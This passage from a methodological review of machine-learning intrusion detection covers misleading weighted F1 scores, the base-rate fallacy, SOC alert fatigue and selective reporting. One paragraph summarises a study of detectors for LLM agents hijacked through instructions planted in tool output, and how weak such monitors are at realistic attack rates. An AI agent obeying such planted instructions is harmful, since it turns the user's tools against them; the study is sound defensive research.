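| LightGBM, both | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.06% | 0.77 |
| Random forest, ordinary | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.13% | 0.43 |
| Random forest, entropy | 0.974 | 0.000 | 4.78% | 0.48 |
| Random forest, both | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.12% | 0.64 |

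None of the six models detected a single attack, yet all had a weighted F1 of at least 0.97. The random forest with entropy features raised about 8,700 false alarms and still scored 0.974. A program that never raises an alert has a weighted F1 of 2b² / (1 + b), where b is the benign share of the records. Here that is 0.9987, higher than any of the models scored. Macro-F1 would have been about 0.50 for all six, making the failure obvious.

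The experiment is strong evidence about weighted F1 but weaker evidence about how detectors handle new attacks. Two infiltration flows provide almost no evidence, since a detector that catches 70 percent of such flows would miss both 9 percent of the time. The 157 Bot flows came from a single botnet on one day, so they are not independent tests. Many of them were probably among the rejected connections that Engelen's group relabelled.

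The ROC AUC values range from 0.43 to 0.77, where random scores would get 0.5. Some models therefore ranked the new attacks slightly above benign traffic, but too weakly to be of much use. If benign and attack scores both followed normal distributions with the same spread, a model with an AUC of 0.77 would detect about 10 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

Weighted F1 is also misleading in less extreme cases. The table compares three more results from Bouke's group (all with both sets of features) to the score of a program that never raises an alert.

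| Test | Model | Weighted F1 | Detection rate | Weighted F1 with no alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, random split | Simple neural network | 0.942 | 61% | 0.89 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, random split | LightGBM | 0.731 | 44% | 0.60 |
| CIC-IDS2017, sample of Friday's flows | LightGBM | 0.508 | 8% | 0.48 |

A weighted F1 of 0.942 sounds excellent, but on UNSW-NB15 it is only 0.05 better than doing nothing.

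Macro-averaging has the opposite weakness, because it gives a class with a handful of test records as much weight as one with a hundred thousand. Engelen's final test set had so few cross-site scripting flows that missing one more could lower that class's F1 by several points and noticeably change the average.

### How to check thresholds and averages

The simplest safeguard is to set the threshold before testing and report how it was chosen. According to Arp and colleagues, a separate validation set is enough to rule out this kind of leakage, but it has to be large. If a researcher sets a threshold for a 1 percent false positive rate using 1,000 benign records, only ten lie above it, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7 percent. The uncertainty is greater if the records are related. The same precautions apply to provenance-based detectors, which look for attacks in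 a graph of a computer's processes, files and connections.

Researchers should then report the detection rate together with both the false positive rate they aimed for and the one they measured on the test data. A gap between the target and measured false positive rates is a direct sign of drift. Measuring low rates also requires many benign test records. With 8,000 benign flows, a false positive rate of 0.01 percent would be less than one false alarm, too few to measure.

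Results for each attack type, reported with the campaign counts that Campos recommends, show failures that averages can hide. In the sample of Friday's traffic, LightGBM caught 18 percent of DDoS flows, 0.1 percent of port-scan flows and no Bot flows. It also helps to compare the detector's scores with those of trivial programs that never raise an alert, always raise one, or raise alerts at random.

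Threshold-free measures such as ROC AUC cover all possible thresholds, but most of those thresholds would produce too many false alarms to be usable. Arp and colleagues suggest calculating the area only up to a false positive rate that analysts could handle, and precision-recall curves are more informative when attacks are rare. Neither change shows whether a researcher could have found a good threshold in advance. On Friday's traffic, LightGBM had a ROC AUC of 0.86, but the threshold chosen from the training data missed 92 percent of the attacks.

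## Low base rates and false alarms

A detector may be useless on a real network even if the researcher used clean data, held out whole campaigns and set the threshold honestly. Attacks are common in benchmarks but very rare in real traffic, so a false positive rate that hardly matters in the test can produce far more false alarms than true alerts in use.

### Precision at different base rates

Suppose a share π of N records are attacks. A detector with detection rate TPR and false positive rate FPR raises TPR · π · N true alerts and FPR · (1 − π) · N false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels N and leaves

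precision = TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)).

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alerts. It turns the probability that an attack triggers an alert into the probability that an alert was triggered by an attack.

A detector that catches 97 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of benign records looks very accurate on a balanced test set. In 10,000 records, it raises 4,850 true alerts and 50 false ones, a precision of 99 percent. On a network where one record in 10,000 is an attack, the same detector has a precision of about 1 percent. A million records contain 100 attacks, of which it catches 97, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign records, so only 97 of its 10,096 alerts are true.

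| Share of attacks | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy with no alerts at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 0.980 | 98.0% | 50% |
| 20% (about the share in CIC-IDS2017) | 96.0% | 0.965 | 98.6% | 80% |
| 3% | 75.0% | 0.846 | 98.9% | 97% |
| 1% | 49.5% | 0.655 | 99.0% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8.9% | 0.162 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.019 | 99.0% | 99.99% |

The formula also gives the false positive rate that a desired precision P requires. Heberlein (2007), in *Statistical Problems with Statistical-based Intrusion Detection*, rearranges it as

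FPR = TPR · π / (1 − π) · (1/P − 1).

For half the alerts to be true, the last factor is 1. With 97 percent detection and one attack in 10,000 records, the false positive rate must be 0.000097, or about 1 in 10,000, roughly a hundredth of the detector's 1 percent. For 90 percent precision, it must be about 1 in 93,000. As a rule of thumb, half the alerts are true when the false positive rate is about as low as the base rate.

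### Which scores depend on the base rate

Adding benign traffic of the same kind to a test set changes precision, F1 and accuracy, but not the detection rate or the false positive rate. A paper can therefore correctly report an F1 of 0.98 on a balanced test set for a detector whose alerts would be 99 percent false on a network where attacks are rare. This can happen without leakage, wrong labels or any other error in the experiment, but it is a mistake to treat precision or F1 from the test set as a forecast.

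When attacks are rare, accuracy stays near 99 percent while precision falls sharply. If 3 percent of records are attacks, a program that flags nothing is 97 percent accurate but detects no attacks.

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed attacks from false alarms, as *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose 300 of 10,000 records are attacks. One detector misses 9 attacks and raises 97 false alarms. Another misses 100 attacks and raises 6 false alarms. Both make 106 errors and are 98.94 percent accurate. In an Android malware experiment by Arp and colleagues, one app in eleven was malicious. When they took the malicious apps from the same store as the benign ones, a detector's accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent, but its detection rate fell from 96.4 to 84.6 percent.

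Arp's group reviewed 30 security papers and found that in 10 percent, the researchers clearly misjudged their results by ignoring the base rate. The group also surveyed the researchers who wrote the 30 papers, and 77 percent of the 49 who replied agreed that the mistake is frequent in the field.

### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) is the standard statement of the problem. The fallacy is to ignore how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. In the paper's opening example, a medical test is 99 percent accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

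Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer. He assumed that its computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day (log entries of what programs and users do) and that it has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000. He treated every ten records as one event, so there are 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. His formula gives these results:

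| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision if the detector catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The detection rate has little effect on precision. Lowering it from 100 to 70 percent reduces precision by at most about eight points, while ten times as many false alarms can reduce it by up to 50. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, not the ability to recognise intrusions, limits how useful a detector can be. For his site, he estimated that the false positive rate had to be below 1 in 100,000 per event.

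He compared this requirement with the few test results available at the time. The best signature-based system in DARPA's evaluation came close, as did two methods that watched the system calls of individual programs. Several other systems, including all the anomaly detectors for which he had results, had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. At his site, only one in ten to one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real.

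The requirement depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson assumed that at least half the alarms must be real, but acknowledged that nobody had tested this in intrusion detection. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. One could argue that total workload matters instead. If the officer accepted nine false alarms for every real one, the permitted false positive rate would be nine times higher, and the site would have at most about 20 alarms a day. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for one serious alert, so one person could handle 20 alarms in three to seven hours. However, Axelsson expected the officer to start ignoring alarms long before the share of false ones got that high.

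### Whether counting records makes the case too bleak

Axelsson admitted that he had partly avoided the question of the right unit of analysis by fixing the unit at ten audit records. Network defenders care about incidents, and one incident can leave many records, so counting records can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

A detector can find an attack without catching every record of it. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores, a threshold of 2.33 catches 75 percent of attack records with a false positive rate of 1 percent. Raising the threshold to 3.52 lowers the detection rate to 30 percent, but it also cuts the false positive rate almost 50-fold, to 0.02 percent. If an attack has ten records and the detector has an independent 30 percent chance of catching each, it has a 97 percent chance of catching at least one. Records from one attack resemble each other,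 so the real chance would be lower, but a detector that misses most records can still be good at detecting attacks.

Counting records can also make a detector look better than it is. If every audit record at Axelsson's site could trigger its own alarm, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would give 20 true alarms and ten false ones a day. Two-thirds of the alarms would be true, but all 20 true alarms would come from just two intrusions. The ten false ones might have ten separate causes, so the officer could have to investigate 12 incidents to find the two real ones.

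False positive rates measured over different units are not comparable. Heberlein imagines one product that classifies whole program runs with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and another that classifies single system calls with a rate of 0.001 percent. Both catch 85 percent of attacks. The second rate is 100 times lower, but each program run makes 200 system calls, so the second product raises twice as many false alarms. If one in 50,000 program runs is an attack, the second product's precision is 0.8 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the first.

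Grouping alerts helps most with attacks that generate many flows. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) describes a neural network for industrial networks with an F1 of 99.35 percent and a false positive rate of 0.56 percent. The testbed carried 340 flows per second. At that rate, the detector would raise about 165,000 false alerts on a day without any attack. These would be spread evenly at a little over 100 a minute, while a flood would add thousands, so an operator who reacted only to sudden jumps in flagged flows would rarely respond to a false alarm. This approach would not catch an intruder who logs in once with a stolen password.

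Risk-based alerting applies the idea to alerts of all kinds. It scores each alert by the other alerts on the same machine or user account, and analysts start with the highest scores. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested five clues in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*: how severe the alert is, how many others occur nearby in time, how varied they are, how rare the alert is, and whether it recurs at regular intervals. Combining all five gave an average ROC AUC of 0.92 on eight alert datasets, against 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. Analysts would therefore reach true alerts much earlier in the queue. However, ROC AUC does not measure how many of the first hundred alerts would be true. Four of the five environments the data came from were also testbeds.

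Attacks remain rare even when alerts are grouped. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined 14.4 million alerts from 578 days at a US supercomputing centre with thousands of machines. Only 1,114 alerts, about 0.01 percent, came from successful attacks. There were three such attacks, and one break-in produced 1,101 of the alerts. It was easy to see once the alerts were grouped by machine, because one server had 1,100 alerts in four hours, compared with an average of 0.14. The other two attacks produced 12 alerts and one alert.

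Suppose the centre had only 1,000 machines, and a detector made one decision per machine per day. Three attacked machines in 578 days would be a base rate of about 1 in 190,000, lower than Axelsson's. A false positive rate of 1 percent would still produce more than 1,900 false alarms for every real one, but analysts would receive ten alarms a day instead of 25,000. Axelsson's unit makes the workload look larger than it has to be, but his point about precision holds for both units.

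Grouping alerts can also hide which machine is under attack. The centre's monitoring tool merged scanning alerts from the same source into one summary, so only 52 percent of the alerts identified the target.

### False alarms in security operations centres

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that reviews an organisation's alerts. Yang's group has published the most informative recent figures, because it matched alerts to a SOC's own reports of confirmed break-ins.

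| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a harmless explanation, such as a security test that the centre itself had ordered. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 SOC practitioners, who attributed most so-called false positives to such triggers. It would therefore be wrong to call 99.99 percent of the centre's alerts detection errors. The share of true alerts is 0.01 percent if failed attempts don't count as attacks and at least 27 percent if they do. Public benchmarks count every launched attack, whether or not it succeeded, so their base rates and those of a SOC measure different things.

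The centre is also unusual because it lets researchers connect from anywhere in the world. The data covers only one network monitoring tool, whose alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022.

Other figures are much less bleak, but they vary widely. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) cites surveys that put the share of false alerts at 20 and 32 percent, while *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites a figure of 51 percent, and 60 to 80 percent from other studies. *ADR* (2026) describes one company's monitoring of its AI agents, in which analysts judged 49 percent of the alerts they reviewed false and another 17 percent correct but harmless. Uetz and colleagues collected reports from organisations that adopted risk-based alerting. At one, the share of true alerts rose from 7 to 33 percent, and at another the share of false alerts fell from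 78 to 48 percent.

None of this suggests that a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would do as well. SOCs switch off or narrow their noisiest rules, so the alerts analysts see have already been filtered. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) notes that narrowing a rule, unlike ranking its alerts, is a permanent change, and a narrower rule may also miss attacks.

Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) and SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) both report that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Microsoft sells security software and a vendor sponsored the SANS paper, so both companies benefit from a high figure. However, the SANS paper's arithmetic is easy to check. At 10 minutes each, 4,500 alerts a day would occupy 94 analysts for a full eight-hour shift.

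### ROC and precision-recall curves

A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate. Arp and colleagues drew both for the same scores on artificial data with one attack for every 100 benign records. At one threshold, the detector catches 99 percent of attacks with a false positive rate of 1 percent. On the ROC curve, that point is almost in the top left corner, where a perfect detector would be. But with 100 attacks and 10,000 benign records, the detector would raise 99 true alerts and 100 false ones. Precision is just under 50 percent, so the point is only halfway up the precision-recall chart.

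ROC and precision-recall curves differ because they measure false alarms against different totals. The ROC curve divides the 100 false alarms by the 10,000 benign records, which gives a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 99 of 199, or about 50 percent. If attacks were 100 times rarer, the ROC curve would stay the same, but precision at that threshold would fall to about 1 percent.

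Heberlein also notes that only a small part of a ROC chart matters in use. If the highest tolerable false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000, the useful part of a chart 10 centimetres wide is a strip 0.01 millimetres across.

Precision-recall curves depend on the base rate of the test set, so a curve from a benchmark with 20 percent attacks will also look good. For the same reason, precision from different test sets is not comparable. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) gives an example from provenance-based detection, where one test of the detector ThreaTrace counted 12,852 items as attack targets and another counted only 40 among 281,585. The paper also uses lift, which is precision divided by the precision of random alerts. Lift makes it easier to see whether a detector has any skill, but it is a poor measure of workload. The detector with 97 percent detection and 1 percent false positives has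 a lift of 96 when one record in 10,000 is an attack, yet 99 percent of its alerts are false.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports the same effect in a new kind of intrusion detection. AI agents use tools such as email and payment services, and an attacker can hijack one by planting instructions in the text that a tool returns. Detectors look for signs of this in the record of the agent's actions. In 11 earlier evaluations, attacks made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. A simple detector tested in the paper, with a ROC AUC of 0.879, caught 77 percent of hijacked sessions and flagged 19 percent of the others. Its precision was about 80 percent on the test set, where half the sessions were attacks, but would be only 7.6 percent, or 12 false alerts for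 every true one, if 2 percent of sessions were attacks. At the same 2 percent, precision was 11.7 percent against ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9 percent against harmless sessions chosen to be hard to tell from attacks, and a published monitor with a ROC AUC of 0.930 on a second benchmark had a precision of 9.6 percent there. One text-based detector stayed precise, but it had apparently learned how the benchmark's makers generated the sessions.

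### How to report a detector's false alarms

Researchers can calculate precision for any base rate from the detection rate and false positive rate they already have. A table of precision at attack shares of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 lets readers find the row closest to their own network. Researchers can also adjust average precision, which summarises the whole precision-recall curve, by recalculating precision at each threshold with the new base rate. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses average precision as its main ranking measure because ROC AUC can stay high when precision is poor at every useful threshold. Readers also benefit from knowing the expected number of false alarms per day and whether each alarm concerns a packet, a flow or a machine.

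The calculation needs an accurate false positive rate, and very low rates are hard to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent benign records, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 benign records with no false alarms, and showing Axelsson's 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Heberlein's most demanding example is a department with 200 workstations that wants to catch four new attacks a year by examining every system call. Even if the department accepts 999 false alarms for each real attack, the false positive rate would have to be about 9 in a billion, and confirming that would take more than 300 million records.

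The more than two million benign flows in CIC-IDS2017 are far from independent, because they come from software that imitated 25 users for five days. A very low false positive rate on that dataset is good evidence about those simulated users but much weaker evidence about real users in an office.

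## Selective reporting and missing detail

Readers can correct for a low base rate if a paper gives the detection rate and the false positive rate, but they cannot correct for results that the researchers left out. Sometimes a whole study went unpublished because its detector scored poorly. More often the selection happens inside a published study. Researchers may run a detector many times and report the best run, use only the datasets where it does well, drop the attack classes it misses, compare it with weak rivals, or choose the main measure after seeing the scores. They can do this without being dishonest, for example by adjusting a detector until it scores well and then describing only the final version.

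### The best of many runs

Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network or the records that each tree in a random forest learns from. A number called the seed determines these choices, and changing it changes the score. Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 94 percent and a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The expected best score in n runs is

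94 + 1.6 · e(n),

where e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Runs | e(n) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 94.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 95.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 96.5% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 97.0% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 98.0% |

Suppose a detector averages 94 percent, but its score varies enough between training runs that the best of 20 is usually about 97 percent. If a researcher reports only that best run, someone who later trains the same detector once has only a 3 percent chance of matching the published score.

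Selective reporting distorts comparisons even more. If a researcher runs a new detector 20 times and an equally good rival once, each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest. The new detector's best run therefore has a 20 in 21 chance of beating the rival's only run, and its average lead is three points.

*Where the Numbers Come From* measures a related effect in provenance-based detectors. The researchers trained two such detectors, Orthrus and Velox, 40 times each on two recordings, CADETS and THEIA, and saved seven copies of each model at different stages of training. They scored the copies by attack detection precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds every attack campaign with few false alarms. They then compared three ways of choosing which copy to report.

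| Detector and recording | Copy with the best test score | Copy from the stage that suited the other 39 models best | Last copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.311 | 0.274 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Choosing each model's saved copy by its test score raised the average by 0.16 to 0.33 compared with using the last copy. Most of this gain came from picking whichever copy happened to do well on the test data. If the models had simply been better at an earlier stage of training, the stage that suited the other 39 models would also have scored well, and the middle column shows that it did not.

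The effect was much smaller elsewhere. Taking the last copy lowered the score in 26 of the 30 configurations in the main comparison, but the median drop was only 0.032. Selection inflated the scores of Orthrus and Velox but did not change their order on either recording.

Four of the nine detectors whose code the researchers inspected used test labels to choose a model or a threshold. The paper for one of them, MAGIC, describes a threshold based on false positives among benign records, but the released code sets the threshold with the test labels, which readers could not have known from the paper alone.

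Reporting the best of several runs can add at most 0.2 points to the score of a detector that averages 99.8 percent on a random split. Selection matters more when the test is strict and scores vary, as with Roy and Minu's scores with whole capture files. In the provenance comparison, five runs of the detector NodLink on CADETS averaged 0.32 and ranged from 0.00 to 0.67. Even Campos's 0.596 for CIC-IDS2017 is the highest of several models and settings he compared on the held-out campaigns, so an untuned detector would probably do worse.

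### Datasets, attack classes, rivals and measures

Testing on more datasets makes it more likely that a new detector will beat its rival on at least one of them by chance. If the two are equally good and each dataset is a coin toss, the new one will score higher on at least one of four datasets 94 percent of the time. A paper that reports only that dataset would show an improvement that does not exist. Using several measures for each dataset adds more chances, although measures calculated from the same predictions usually agree.

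Dropping difficult attack classes can raise an average score substantially. Suppose a detector has an F1 score of 0.99 on 12 classes and 0.30 on three others. Its macro-F1 is 0.85 with all 15 classes and 0.99 without the difficult three. Campos notes that Maseer and colleagues reported accuracies above 99 percent on CIC-IDS2017 for only a subset of its classes. There can be good reasons to leave a class out. Campos excluded some from his own multiclass tests because they had only one campaign and he could not sensibly merge them with others. Papers should name the missing classes beside the score.

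A weak baseline makes an ordinary detector look like an advance. The boxplot rule that beat Kitsune is one example, and Arp and colleagues found another in software security. VulDeePecker, a neural network with 1.2 million parameters that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, caught 81.8 percent of them at a false positive rate of 2.9 percent. A linear support vector machine with 66,000 parameters caught 96.3 percent at the same false positive rate. Their ROC AUCs were almost identical, at 0.984 and 0.986, so comparing only ROC AUC would have hidden the difference.

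Papers rarely say when the researchers chose their measure, so it is hard to prove that they chose it after the experiment. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* argues that the right measure depends on the relative cost of missed attacks and false alarms, so researchers have to choose it before the experiment. The literature has no common measure that would limit their choice. In *Are Intrusion Detection Studies Evaluated Consistently?* (2016), Munaiah, Meneely and colleagues identified 22 measures in use, covering speed and energy consumption as well as detection. They read a sample of 495 papers from the IEEE database, judged 159 relevant, and used the relevant share for each measure to estimate how many papers in the whole database reported it.

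| Measure | Estimated papers |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | 889 |
| Detection rate (recall) | 627 |
| Accuracy | 512 |
| Precision | 205 |
| ROC curve or its area | 171 |
| F1 score or similar | 48 |

Munaiah and colleagues concluded that few papers report both precision and detection rate, and that this had improved only marginally over time. They estimated the overlap by multiplying the two shares, 0.35 and 0.33, which assumes that reporting one measure is unrelated to reporting the other. Researchers who calculate precision probably calculate detection rate as well, so the estimate is likely too low. But the table supports their main point without that assumption, because even if every paper that gave precision also gave the detection rate, two-thirds of the papers with a detection rate would still lack precision. Many of them may give the false positive rate, which a reader can combine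 with the detection rate to calculate precision at any base rate, but the study did not count the papers that report both rates.

### The evidence for publication bias

Publication bias means that favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones. The usual way to look for it is a funnel plot. *Bias detection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, explains that each study is a dot, placed horizontally by the size of the effect it found and vertically by its precision, with the smallest standard errors at the top. Precise studies cluster around the true effect and imprecise ones scatter widely on both sides, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If small, unfavourable studies go unpublished, one of the lower corners is empty and the average effect is too high. The chapter simulates 100 studies of a treatment that does nothing. The average effect is −0.002 standard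 deviations without publication bias, and 0.27 when 96 percent of the studies are published only if they show a significant benefit.

Tian and Zhu applied this method to 51 studies selected from 203 database records. They measured effect size as the accuracy of an AI-based detector minus that of a traditional one, which relies on fixed rules or attack signatures. The average gain was 21.15 percentage points. Most studies fell on the right side of the funnel plot, where AI does better, and few fell on the left. Egger's test, which checks whether studies with larger standard errors report larger effects, gave p < 0.001. Gains also rose with publication year between 2022 and 2025. Tian and Zhu interpreted the asymmetry as a sign of publication bias, but acknowledged that real differences between the studies could explain some of it.

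Accuracy scores can produce a lopsided funnel even if nobody suppresses a study. The standard error of a score p measured on n independent records is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which shrinks as p approaches 100 percent. With 10,000 records, it is 0.40 points for a score of 80 percent, 0.10 for 99 percent and 0.03 for 99.9 percent. For the gap between two detectors, the two variances add up. Suppose every new detector is 99 percent accurate on 1,000 records, the rivals differ in quality, and the two detectors' errors are independent.

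| Rival's accuracy | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 points | 0.76 points |
| 78% | 21 points | 1.35 points |
| 60% | 39 points | 1.58 points |

Studies that compare against weak baselines have both larger gains and larger standard errors, so their points fall towards the lower right of a funnel plot. Egger's test detects this pattern.

Tian and Zhu's standard errors are also hard to interpret. A fixed-effect average, which treats all studies as estimates of the same gain, always has a smaller standard error than the most precise study in it. Their average has a 95 percent confidence interval of 17.4 to 24.9 points, or a standard error of about 1.9 points, so every study must have had a larger one. But a gain from 78 to 99 percent on 10,000 test records has a standard error of only 0.4 points, and many of the benchmarks are far larger. The standard errors must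 therefore reflect something other than the number of test records. The article does not explain what, and its list of the data extracted from each study includes neither standard errors nor test-set sizes, so the height of the dots has no clear meaning. Calculating standard errors from the number of records would not have solved the problem, because flows from one campaign are not independent.

The studies also differ too much for a single funnel plot. They use different datasets, attacks and baseline detectors, and Tian and Zhu calculate that 82.3 percent of the variation in their results is not due to chance. Their test of this variation has 26 degrees of freedom, which means 27 comparisons, so the average covers at most 27 of the 51 studies. The gap on the left of the plot isn't necessarily a sign of selective reporting either. Tian and Zhu describe it as widest where AI would be significantly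 worse than traditional detection, but few studies would land there anyway if AI-based detectors really are better on these datasets. The rise in gains over time could reflect better models, as Tian and Zhu suggest, but also easier datasets, weaker baselines or more selective reporting.

Some details of Tian and Zhu's review are inconsistent. They date their search to April 2024 but include 11 studies from 2025. This may be a slip for April 2025, since the journal received the manuscript in May 2025. They removed 88 irrelevant records and nine duplicates from 203, which should leave 106, but they report 79. In their table, they label one of the 51 studies a review, although they meant to include only studies with experimental data.

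PeerJ's *Review History* includes the referees' comments on the article. One referee called the analysis comprehensive and methodologically sound. The other asked for Egger's test or a similar one, said it was unclear how the comparisons had been standardised across measures, datasets and models, and objected that accuracy is misleading when attacks are rare. This referee suggested presenting the work as a qualitative review unless the quantitative method became clearer. The final article includes Egger's test and defines traditional detection, but gives little detail on standardisation beyond the choice of accuracy as the common measure. Only the more critical referee reviewed the revised version, and the only public comment from that round is a recommendation to read another paper.

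Tian and Zhu's analysis is weak evidence of publication bias in intrusion detection. Bias is still plausible, since researchers in most fields have reasons to publish successes, but some lower scores are published. For example, Campos cites a comparison on the UNSW-NB15 dataset in which a neural network was 92 percent accurate and two simpler models were 90 and 88 percent accurate.

The high published scores can also be explained without publication bias. Campos matched them with default settings and a random split, so most researchers who follow the usual procedure would have no poor result to hide. Unpublished failures are more likely to distort claims that one detector beats another, where a point or two decides the winner.

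### Surveys of practice

Surveys of how researchers run and describe their experiments give firmer evidence than the funnel plot. In 2010, Tavallaee and two colleagues surveyed 276 studies of anomaly-based intrusion detection and found common flaws in experimental practice.

Arp and colleagues checked the 30 security papers in their review for ten pitfalls. Every paper had at least three, but the papers discussed only 22 percent of the instances. Sampling bias, meaning data that does not represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90 percent of the papers, and data snooping in 73 percent. More than half the papers used unsuitable performance measures, and more than half tested only in the laboratory. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832, where 1 is perfect agreement) before settling their disagreements with a third reviewer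 present.

Missing detail made some pitfalls impossible to assess. The reviewers could not rule out tuning on the test data when a paper did not describe its tuning, or leakage when it did not explain how the researchers split or scaled the data. They gave the papers the benefit of the doubt in these cases, so the true rates may be higher. However, the 30 papers were not a random sample, and only four are about network intrusion detection. The percentages describe research at the most selective security conferences, not the larger literature where most of the 99 percent scores appear.

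Arp's group then contacted 135 of the papers' authors, and 49 replied, who had written 13 of the 30 papers. On average, 63 percent agreed with the group's findings. Every respondent accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall, and the average was 2.77. Of the respondents, 62 percent thought biased parameter selection was easy to avoid, but 44 percent neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping was easy to avoid. Authors who disliked the study may have been less likely to reply, so the agreement could be overstated.

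Later surveys do not show a clear improvement. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with Arp's study, looked for nine pitfalls in all 72 papers on large language models published at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7 percent of the instances. Arp's figure was 22 percent, but the two studies cover different subjects and mostly different pitfalls, so the difference does not establish a decline.

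*A Systematic Literature Review on Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ahmed, Mostafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 125 papers published between January 2022 and May 2025. Most reported near-perfect accuracy, most used old datasets such as KDD99 and NSL-KDD, and none tested a detector on a production network. Only 4 percent focused on attackers who try to fool the model.

The record counts in this review are also inconsistent. Ahmed's group took up to 1,000 results from one database, 200 from a second and 100 from a third, and had 1,299 records after removing duplicates within each database. They then report removing another 1,011 duplicates, which would leave 288. But the largest database alone supplied about 1,000 different records, so removing overlaps between databases could not have left so few. The review's broad findings match those of other surveys, but nobody could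 repeat its selection of papers from this description.

In a 2026 review, Campos finds that random splits remain common and criticizes many studies for omitting their preprocessing steps, model design or method of splitting the data.

### How to make selection visible

Reporting all the runs is the most direct remedy for best-of-many selection. *Where the Numbers Come From* recommends reporting the number of runs, the mean, an uncertainty interval, and the lowest and highest scores, with a target of at least five runs. Five may be too few to compare detectors with similar scores. If the standard deviation across runs is 1.6 points, the difference between two detectors' means is uncertain by about ±2.3 points with five runs each and about ±1 point with 20. Repeated runs on a fixed split measure only how much the training varies, not how the detector would perform on other attack campaigns.

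*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) adds seeds, hardware, code and the tuning procedure to the minimum a paper should report, and says researchers should tune baselines the same way as their own method. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* also recommends reporting the range of settings searched and the effort spent on the search. Readers can then adjust the winning score, for example by subtracting about three points if it is the best of 20 runs with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. For intrusion detection, a complete description also includes the exact dataset release, the rule for splitting it, and every class and column the researchers removed.

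Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, data and measures before the experiment. In a Registered Report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the result whatever it is. *Bias detection* cites a comparison in psychology in which 31 of 71 Registered Reports (44 percent) had positive results, against 146 of 152 ordinary articles (96 percent). Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt, but its size suggests that ordinary publication filters out many negative results.

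Preregistration is less useful on a public benchmark, since researchers often know in advance which detectors do well on it. *Where the Numbers Come From* avoids this problem by reserving two recordings for a single preregistered test. For another recording, its researchers decided beforehand to limit the detector to ten alerts in the main test. The detector found both attack campaigns with that limit and neither with a limit of five. Because the researchers set the limit in advance, readers know they did not choose ten after seeing five fail.

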